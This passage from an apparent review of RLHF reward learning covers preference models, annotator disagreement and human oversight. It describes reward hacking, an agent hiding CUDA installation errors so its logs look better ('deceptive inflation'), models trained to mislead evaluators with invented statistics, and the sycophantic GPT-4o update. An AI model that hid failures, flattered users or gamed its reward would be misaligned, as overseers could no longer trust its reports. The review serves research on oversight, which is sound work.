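In a later experiment, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model marked two replies as good and two as bad. Learning from both groups was faster than learning from either alone, but the model also learned to exploit the reward model's flaws faster. Partway through training, it began to do worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4, which had no part in the training.

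Optimization also makes such mistakes much easier to find. Before training, someone checking random replies would have needed to read about a million to find the harmful one. After training, it is nearly always the first reply they see. This is a strong argument for judging the model's own recent outputs, even when mistakes don't accumulate over a long task, provided the person recognizes the reply as harmful. But correcting the reward model may lead the next round of training to another reply that the reward model overrates, and no theorem here limits how many rounds of correction could be needed.

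### An experiment with equal numbers of labels

None of these experiments keeps the number of labels fixed and changes only whose errors they mark. Doing so would require a target the experimenter knows exactly, such as a program that decides whether any output is acceptable. The program should include a few rare prohibitions, like the one on action 17. The task should be one the starting model can't already do well, because otherwise even misleading labels might improve the model's score.

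Every learner would start from the same model and receive, say, 10,000 labels from this program, with the same number of them marking errors. One would get labels on its own outputs, with a new set collected after each round of training. Another would get labels on its own outputs from before training. A third would get labels on the latest outputs of a sibling, trained in the same way from the same starting model but with different random choices. The sibling's errors should be about as subtle as the learner's own. If the errors came from a much weaker model instead, a difference in results might only confirm that near misses are more useful than obvious mistakes.

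The experimenter would then measure how often each trained model produces unacceptable outputs, including the rare prohibited ones. If the model has a reward model, the experimenter would also measure how closely its judgments of outputs from unrelated models match the program's. A learner that does well only on its own outputs has learned to behave acceptably without recovering the target.

Repeating the experiment with different task lengths and values of $\beta$ would help explain any advantage of using a model's own errors. If they matter because mistakes accumulate, as in the driving example, the advantage should grow with the length of the task. If they matter because training favors outputs that the reward model overrates, the advantage should appear even on one-step tasks and grow as $\beta$ falls. If the sibling's errors work just as well, developers could reuse corrections across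 similar models instead of collecting new ones for each.

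## Do people's choices come from one reward in the way the model assumes?

When a program labels the outputs in an experiment, every label follows one fixed rule, but people's comparisons may not. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all the choices depend on a single reward, and that only the difference between two outputs' rewards affects how often one beats the other. Only some violations of these assumptions are visible in the data.

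### What disagreement and cycles can show

People who compare chatbot replies often disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that Bai and colleagues found a lot of disagreement in the judgments they collected for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The Bradley-Terry model predicts disagreement whenever two outputs are close in value, so this finding alone isn't evidence against it.

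An average rate of agreement is also a weak test. Suppose two annotators who judge the same pair agree 70 percent of the time. Every pair might split people about 82 to 18, which would mean the two rewards in each pair differ by about 1.5. Or everyone might agree on about 40 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. A developer needs many judgments of the same pair to distinguish these cases.

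Such frequencies allow a sharper test. Fang and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry model implies *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if people prefer A to B and B to C at least half of the time, they must prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. In the earlier example of uneven attention, people preferred A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 88 percent, so under the model they should have preferred A to C at least 88 percent of the time, but they did so only 60 percent of the time. Replacing the logistic function with another curve wouldn't help, because the same condition holds for a broad family of models based on differences in reward.

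A cycle is a more extreme failure. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can reproduce those majorities. But isolated cycles prove little. Suppose someone follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. If she judges each pair once, her answers will form a cycle about 13 percent of the time by chance. If she values all three equally, they will form one 25 percent of the time. Researchers therefore need to compare the number of cycles they observe with the number that noise alone would produce.

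A cycle among majorities also doesn't mean that any individual is inconsistent. If a third of annotators rank the outputs A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Testing whether individuals have cyclic preferences requires each person to judge all three pairs several times.

### What training recovers when no reward fits

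Developers fit Bradley-Terry scores whether or not any scores match the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they get. Let $p_{ij}$ be how often people prefer reply $i$ to reply $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the share of comparisons that involve this pair. With unlimited data, training chooses the scores that minimize

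$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}),$$

where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the frequency the scores predict. The KL divergence is zero when the real and predicted frequencies match, and grows as they move apart. If some set of scores fits exactly, training recovers the right frequency for every pair that people compared. Otherwise it compromises, and the compromise depends on how often each pair appears.

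Suppose people prefer output A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. If the three pairs appear equally often, the reward model's best-fitting scores are equal. If the developer shows the first two pairs ten times as often as the third, the scores are about 1.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C 78 percent of the time, but they actually choose C 70 percent of the time. Making a different pair rare would put a different output first, so the ranking comes entirely from the developer's choice of pairs.

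A perfect fit doesn't prove that the scores measure what anyone wants, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever winning and losing replies come independently from two sources. A developer might, for example, take every winner from a strong chatbot and every loser from a weak one. If the strong chatbot gives reply A 60 percent of the time and the weak one gives it 20 percent of the time, A's score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The score measures how much more likely the strong chatbot is to write A than the weak one is, so it measures quality only to the extent that the strong chatbot writes good replies more often.

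### Judging the decision instead of the reward

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questions a different assumption. The usual model assumes that people compare two short stretches of an agent's behavior, called segments, by adding up the rewards in each. In one of the paper's examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall that it has not yet hit, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second segment, even though the first has the higher total because the scrape lowers the second's reward and the crash hasn't happened yet.

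Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most an agent can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment is

$$\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The log-odds of preferring one segment to another are then the difference in their regrets, so the segment with lower regret is more likely to be preferred. This differs from adding up rewards. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high total reward but also high regret, because it was a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

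The two models make the same predictions when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Two final replies to the same prompt meet these conditions reasonably well. The predictions can differ for a reply in the middle of a conversation, where a good clarifying question may bring little immediate reward but lead to a better answer later.

### Three settings where summed rewards are not enough

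Knox and colleagues prove that, in three settings, unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the best behavior even if people do judge segments by total reward.

One case where people's choices can fail to show what an agent should do is when people make no mistakes. The earlier gamble between A and C was an example with uncertain outcomes, but Knox and colleagues show that this can also happen when outcomes are certain. Suppose an agent can leave a room immediately for a reward of -10, or in two steps with equal rewards, and people compare only single steps. If each of the two steps has a reward of -1, the slower exit is better, because its total is -2. If each has a reward of -6, the slower exit is worse, because its total is -12. In both cases, people always prefer either of the slower steps to the immediate exit, so their choices can't show which exit the agent should use. As before,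 occasional mistakes would reveal the size of the difference in reward.

The unknown constant does harm when the agent's actions affect when a task ends, unlike in standard RLHF. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should take the shortest path. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns each loss into a gain of 1, and the agent should now avoid the goal forever. Yet people comparing two segments of equal length make the same choices under both rewards, because both totals rise by the same amount. In Knox and colleagues' experiments on such tasks, learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically until they added a workaround.

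In the last setting, each segment is a single step and the learner doesn't know how much people discount later rewards. An agent might have to choose between earning 2 now and earning 1 now plus 1.5 at the next step. The second option is worth 2.35 if a reward at the next step counts for 0.9 of its value, but only 1.75 if it counts for half, so the better choice depends on the discount. The learner can infer the rewards from comparisons of single steps, but not the discount. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known chatbots learned from segments of this length. The missing discount matters for them if a chatbot should sometimes give a slightly worse reply to improve the rest of the conversation.

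### Why regret identifies the best behavior

If people judge by regret, comparisons determine the best behavior in all three settings. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of segments an unlimited number of times and choose the segment with less regret more than half the time.

A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, and regret can't be negative. So the optimal segments tie with each other and beat all the rest. Any reward that reproduces people's choices must put the same segments at the top, and so must make the same actions optimal in every state. This argument depends only on which segment people choose more often, so it holds whether or not they sometimes choose by mistake.

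The theorem shows that the best behavior can be recovered, but not the size of the rewards. It also assumes that annotators know the best decision in each situation, which they need to judge regret correctly, whereas adding up rewards requires only an opinion about what happened. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic where people have less expertise. A developer who wants an agent to make better decisions than its annotators can't safely assume that the annotators will recognize those decisions.

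### What people did in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed participants who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 judgments from 50 people. Because the researchers had taught participants the rewards, they could compare the participants' choices with a known target.

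For a given difference in total reward between two segments, people tended to favor the one that left the van in a better position. The regret model takes this into account, and it predicted choices better than summed rewards did. It assigned the choices people actually made a geometric mean probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for summed rewards and 50 percent for guessing. Neither model was close to predicting individual choices.

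The practical results are more encouraging for the usual summed-reward model. With about 18 to 90 judgments, learning from regret produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did, but with about 180 or more, both always produced it. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch it did worse than random driving, so the choice of pairs mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

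### When annotators want different things

Suppose half of all annotators strongly prefer reply A and the other half strongly prefer reply B. Together they choose A 50 percent of the time, as they would if nobody had a preference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a case like this to prove that a learner can't work out the mix of preferences if each person makes just one choice between two replies, even with infinitely many people.

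The problem also arises when people are unevenly split. Suppose 60 percent of people value A 3 points above B, and the other 40 percent value B 3 points above A. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, people choose A about 59 percent of the time. The result is the same if 20 percent value A 3 points above B and 80 percent are indifferent. Yet choosing A displeases 40 percent of the first population and nobody in the second.

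Comparisons can also favor an output that is worse on average. Suppose 60 percent of people gain 1 point from output A, 40 percent gain 10 points from output B, and neither group gains anything from the other output. The average gain is 4 for B and 0.6 for A, but if everyone reliably chooses what they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the time. The choices would be identical if the larger group gained 10 points from A and the smaller group gained 1 from B, but then A would be much better on average. No algorithm can distinguish these two populations using only their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons from a mix of people can fail to show which output has the higher average value if the comparisons aren't labeled by who made them.

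Mistakes can change which option wins. If the same people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the larger group, which has little at stake, often picks B by mistake, while the other group almost never picks A. A then wins only 44 percent of the time, so B comes out ahead. But if everybody's gains double, the larger group makes fewer mistakes and A wins 53 percent of the time, although B still has the higher average. The mistakes carry some information about how much people care, but the learner can't rely on them to rank the options correctly.

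Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a minor inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information about how to afford college.

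### Pooled comparisons work like an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when all pairs appear equally often, fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everybody's choices ranks outputs by their average share of wins. Voting theorists call this ranking rule the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that Direct Preference Optimization ranks outputs by the same rule.

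The Borda count can reject an output that beats every alternative. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time. But B beats C every time and A 40 percent of the time, so B's average is 70 percent to A's 60, and the Borda count ranks B first. If the developer had left out C, A would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests borrowing other rules from the study of voting, including ones that always choose the output that beats every other when one exists.

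These percentages nearly match those in the example of uneven attention, where everyone had the same values but C's faults were hard to see next to A. A developer who sees only the pooled choices wouldn't know whether to help annotators notice more or to treat them as two groups with different preferences.

Annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger group falsely ranks C above B, B's average falls to 40 percent and C's rises to 50. A's stays at 60, so A, the larger group's favorite, now wins.

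The Borda count reflects how much people care only through where each output falls in their own ranking, so it can neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this limit can also be an advantage, because letting a few people with extreme preferences decide the result would be dangerous.

They also prove that pooling preserves the order of average values if individual differences affect every output in the same way, like independent random noise drawn from one well-behaved distribution. This describes small differences in taste reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant, which matters a lot to some users and hardly at all to others.

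### One dataset with two standards

Mixed standards can come from the instructions as well as from the people. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then showed the models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

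| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, using the low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of scores for each reply, and the range is wider when the comparisons conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked replies by the score at the bottom 1 percent of that range. The same kind of model ranked the harmful reply higher 32.1 percent of the time when they used the ordinary ranking method, so the improvement came from ranking disputed replies cautiously. They tested the scores only on existing replies and did not train a chatbot on them.

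The ranges alone were also enough to reveal the mixture. Differences between replies explained 63 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 53 percent when it was trained on harmlessness alone, and 41 percent when it was trained on both. A developer can tell from a low figure that something is missing, but not what it is.

### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram and colleagues show that a developer can learn much more by asking each person to choose the best of three replies than by asking them to compare two. Suppose the replies are formal, neutral and casual. Half the annotators value them at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half at −3, 0 and 3. In any comparison of two replies, each reply gets half the choices. When people choose among all three, with the usual noise, the formal and casual replies each get about 47.6 percent of the choices and the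 neutral one gets 4.7 percent. If everyone were indifferent, each reply would get a third.

Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved the general theorem in an economics paper, *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (2012), and Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for chatbots. The theorem is that one choice per person from three or more options determines the whole distribution of preferences in a population, given infinitely many people and several assumptions. Each person's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and their choices must follow the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options. The features must vary freely over some range around zero. Extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's averages and higher moments to determine it. People's weights must also be unrelated to the replies they see.

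That last assumption fails if, for example, doctors judge most of the medical replies. The first is also hard to meet, because nobody has a complete list of the features people care about in a reply. Comparing two replies at a time, rather than three, can also determine a person's weights if the comparisons are varied enough and the developer knows which choices came from that person. But each person must judge more distinct pairs as the number of features grows, and must judge each pair many times to show how often they prefer one reply to the other.

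Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Their method alternates between estimating each person's likely type and training a separate model for each type. For the two opposite types, the best model predicted 58 percent of choices correctly after training on choices among three options, compared with 52 and 55 percent after training on pairs. All of these scores were well below the 76 and 77 percent reached by models trained on plentiful data with the correct types.

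A developer who knows the types must still decide how a single chatbot should serve all of them. Chidambaram and colleagues chose to minimize the loss of whichever group does worst. In a test based on opinion polls from four countries, this reduced the worst group's loss from 3.18 under ordinary training to 1.73. A developer who cared about the average loss would choose differently from the same data.

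### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The following month, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Early trials with users had looked favorable, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

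A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone at the time. People can be pleased by flattery and still not want a chatbot that flatters them, so more ratings would only make a reward model better at predicting approval. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

### Whether a rough model is good enough

The Bradley-Terry model could be wrong in detail and still rank outputs well enough. Skalse and Abate's work on harmless errors supports this in principle, and the delivery task supports it in practice, since both models led to near-optimal driving once they had enough judgments. But that task had only a few kinds of reward, and the researchers could compute the best route for any reward they inferred. Chatbot replies differ in far more ways, and training pushes the chatbot toward replies that the reward model overrates.

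Average accuracy can also hide important errors. In the experiment with HH-RLHF, combining the two standards lowered the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by only about 4 percentage points compared with training on helpfulness alone. But the combined model scored a quarter of the harmful replies higher than safe ones. The rough assumption of a single reward is easiest to defend when people broadly agree about what is good and no group has much more at stake than the others.

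Developers could check this by asking the same people about the same pairs again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or indifference hidden by a forced choice. Repeated judgments can distinguish the two populations in which A won 59 percent of the time. People give the same answer twice about 91 percent of the time in the population where everyone has a strong preference one way or the other, but only about 58 percent of the time in the one where 80 percent are indifferent. The second question has to come late enough that people don't just remember their first answer. Letting people say they have no preference would also help.

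Developers can't tell from repeated comparisons how much people have at stake, or whether a consistent preference is just a bias toward longer replies. To measure the stakes, they would need something like Whitfill and Slocum's questions about how much people would pay for a better reply. Detecting the bias would require pairs of replies for which they already know the correct choice.

A developer could also test directly whether a poor fit matters by training two reward models on the same annotators' judgments of the same replies, changing only how often each pair appears, and having both models rank new replies from the trained chatbot. With enough data, an exact Bradley-Terry fit would give the same ranking both times. If the rankings differ by more than chance would explain, the developer's choice of pairs is affecting which replies the chatbot learns to give.

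## Can the people who compare outputs see the errors?

An annotator whose choices all come from one reward can still pick the worse of two outputs if she can't see its flaws. A reply may rest on a web page she never opens, or an agent may do most of its work in the background and show her only a log. The result that comparisons determine the best behavior assumes that people see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues study what happens when they don't.

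In their model, a person sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the sequence of events $s$ that produced it. If $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to each sequence and $G(s)$ is that sequence's total reward, she values the observation at

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

She then chooses between observations, and her choices have the usual Bradley-Terry noise. A standard reward model treats these choices as judgments of what happened, so it learns how good things look to her.

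### How hiding an error message wins

In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips. The driver is worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can install CUDA in the ordinary way, which logs both successes and failures, or it can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that only successes appear in the log. The person dislikes hidden failures, so the agent loses an extra point for each one.

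When the log shows the driver but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, for a total of −5. If she finds these equally likely, she values the log at −2, compared with −4 for a log with a visible failure. She therefore chooses the log without CUDA 88 percent of the time, even when it hides a failure she would consider worse than the visible one.

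Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. The agent's options after installing the driver are then:

| What the agent does | True average reward | How good it looks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA with ordinary logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last option, and further comparisons would only confirm it. If a hidden failure loses $r$ extra points, hiding errors beats ordinary logging whenever the person thinks the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is below $5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, she would have to be more than 83 percent sure of a concealed failure for ordinary logging to win.

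But too much suspicion also causes trouble. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, and she is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, for a reward of 1, but she would estimate the reward from the resulting log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible has an average reward of −2.5, both in fact and in her estimate. Training therefore selects the CUDA attempt, which will probably fail, because she rates it higher than the silent log.

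### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two failures. For a way of behaving $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average reward and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ how good it looks. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which people overestimate what happened, counting zero when they don't, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

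An agent's behavior is *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to people than some reference behavior and makes them overestimate the agent more. Hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. The definition concerns only the effect on people's beliefs, so the agent need not intend to deceive anyone.

In *overjustification*, people underestimate the agent less, but its true reward is lower. The doomed installation reduces the underestimate from 5.4 to 0 but also reduces the true reward from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to plan the next week.

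Their theorem assumes that a given situation always produces the same observation. If standard RLHF, with unlimited comparisons, selects a behavior that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, that behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because the selected behavior has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one. Its $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore be larger, which means that $E^+$ is higher or $E^-$ is lower. The same holds for Direct Preference Optimization. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss.

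A person who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would judge it correctly on average even from a poor log, because she would know how often a silent log means failure. But training changes the agent's behavior, so her knowledge goes out of date. She might be right to guess that half of the starting agent's silent logs conceal a failure, but once training has favored hiding failures, every silent log conceals one.

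People can't always avoid the problem by judging differently. Suppose actions B and C have results that look identical, but B's result is terrible and C's is excellent. Action A has a mediocre result that looks different, and C occasionally leads to A's result by accident. If people favor how the results of B and C look, training selects B, because B produces that look every time and C doesn't. If they favor how A's result looks, training selects A. In both cases, training fails to select C, the best action.

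### When knowing the person's beliefs is enough

A developer who knew what people believed could interpret their choices accordingly. Lang and colleagues prove that, with exact knowledge of $B$, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every sequence up to a constant and any addition $G'$ that meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the person's beliefs about every observation,

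$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o,$$

and it must be a sum of rewards for the individual states in a sequence. Sometimes the only addition that meets both conditions is zero, and then no ambiguity remains.

This happens in their second example, where the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Ordinary logging records only NumPy's failures, so silence after Python could mean NumPy installed correctly or the agent never tried. Suppose Python is worth 1 point and NumPy adds 5. If the person is 90 percent sure silence means success, she values the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, and the learner can't work out the separate values of Python and NumPy from that one number.

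The learner can get the missing information from other logs. If the agent tries to install NumPy without Python, the attempt fails visibly, and comparing this with doing nothing shows that a failure lowers the score by 1 point. Python followed by a visible NumPy failure is worth 0, so Python alone must be worth 1. The learner can then calculate that Python and NumPy together are worth (5.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 6. This works only because a failure lowers the score by the same amount whether or not Python is installed.

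In the CUDA example, the ambiguity remains. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, and the value of either kind of success can't be worked out from any other log. Each has a true total value of 11. If the person thinks the two are equally likely, values of −89 for an ordinary success and 111 for one with error messages switched off would fit her choices just as well, because the average is still 11. A learner that settled on those values would hide errors even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

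Lang and colleagues tried both methods on four simulated cases. Learning with the correct beliefs led to the best behavior in three of them, while standard reward learning did so in none. In the fourth, a CUDA case, the agent that learned with the correct beliefs still hid errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough mistake in the assumed beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred rewards.

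### Modeling beliefs as features

No annotator assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or an explanation is clear. If feature $i$ is worth $r_i$, is actually present to degree $\lambda_i$, and seems to the person to be present to degree $\epsilon_i$, then

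$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i r_i, \qquad \text{apparent value} = \sum_i \epsilon_i r_i.$$

In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they rewarded it. A learner that knew what the evaluators believed could conclude that they value grasping, and stop rewarding the pose they had mistaken for it.

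Suppose a person scores one reply at 10, believing it to be 80 percent correct and completely clear. She scores another at 5, believing it to be half correct and not clear at all. The learner can infer from the second score that full correctness is worth 10 points, and then from the first that full clarity is worth 2. If the first reply is in fact completely wrong, the learner can lower its score from 10 to 2. But if she always judges replies to be equally correct and clear, the learner can infer only that the two features together are worth 12. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

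To use this method, a developer needs to know which features people care about, how much of each feature they think a reply has, and how much it really has. The developer can't infer what people think from their choices alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. The hardest part is knowing what the reply really has, because lowering the wrong reply's score to 2 requires detecting the error that the person missed.

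Lang and Forré relax the need for an exact model. The developer can use a different set of features if a linear formula translates them into the person's own and the translation also matches her beliefs. They propose looking for such features inside large pretrained models. Researchers can already partly translate these models' internal representations into concepts that people understand. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. Even if a pretrained model represents correctness internally, somebody would still have to confirm that the feature tracks correctness on replies that people can't check.

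### What people missed in three and ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people detect a model's errors before and after the model is trained with RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. In the other task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions and a small model with about 7 billion parameters.

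For the passage questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot responses. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
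|---|---:|---:|
| Passage questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become less careful. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the passage questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments.

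For a time, researchers often took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions no longer contained enough information to answer. The reward models never saw the passages. The trained model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by sounding convincing. The training code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

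When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training on the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only this setup, without human evaluators. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, so the original failure also depended on other details. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

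Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited the evaluators' information, because real judges often lack the time to check a long source. The experiment is therefore a reasonable illustration of Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the judge sees too little, but poor evidence about training where the judge sees enough. The finding about the evaluators themselves is better supported. Even before RLHF, they accepted more than 40 percent of the wrong answers to the passage questions.

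### Help from AI systems

Showing annotators every failed command would prevent the CUDA failure, because they would see the trick. More information helps less when annotators can already see everything but lack the time or expertise to judge it. AI assistants might help them by checking sources, running tests or criticizing the output. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, often with this kind of help.

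The results so far are mixed. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-4, which got 75 percent of them right by itself. Participants were told that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but not overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4. With or without this guidance, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

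Overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision here. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would be right 75 percent of the time without finding any errors. Someone who caught 40 percent of its errors and wrongly rejected 13 percent of its correct answers would also be right about 75 percent of the time, but would be far more useful for finding errors.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. They conclude that people's own knowledge probably explains part of the gain, because participants could answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models come to know more than the people supervising them. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which similarly found that combining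 people with AI helped when the people were better at the task than the AI and usually hurt when they were worse.

People's effort and their attitudes toward AI also affect how many errors they report. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to save work by reporting fewer errors, and those with a more favorable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Paying for accuracy might counteract this. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project that paid reviewers a bonus for fixing mistakes in video descriptions and penalized them for wrong corrections. But training the annotators was the project's largest cost and the main reason it stopped at about 4,000 videos.

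Another option is to let AI systems do most of the checking. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) argues that thorough review of even one conversation is often feasible only with AI help. Its researchers supervised two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as annotators. They trusted the models to detect failures because the conversations came from much weaker systems, an advantage that a developer lacks when checking its own strongest model. The researchers also relied heavily on agreement between the two annotators, which does not reveal errors that both models miss.

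### How many errors people need to find

Supporters of assisted judging can reply that people don't have to find every error. Suppose a faulty reply is more polished than a correct one. Annotators who miss the fault choose the faulty reply 62 percent of the time, and those who notice it choose it 5 percent of the time. If a share $d$ of annotators notice, the faulty reply loses overall when

$$0.05\,d + 0.62\,(1-d) < 0.5,$$

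which requires $d$ to be above about 21 percent. An AI critic that raised detection from 10 to 30 percent would therefore reverse the result, even though most annotators would still miss the fault. The critic may manage this because confirming an error that somebody has pointed out is often easier than finding it.

This reply is persuasive for errors that some annotators notice, but it fails for errors that almost nobody notices, because collecting more judgments can't correct a mistake that nearly all annotators make. An average catch rate therefore can't show whether assisted judges find enough errors of each kind. If they catch 90 percent of 90 easy errors and 5 percent of 10 hard ones, they catch about 82 percent overall, but training can still favor the hard errors.

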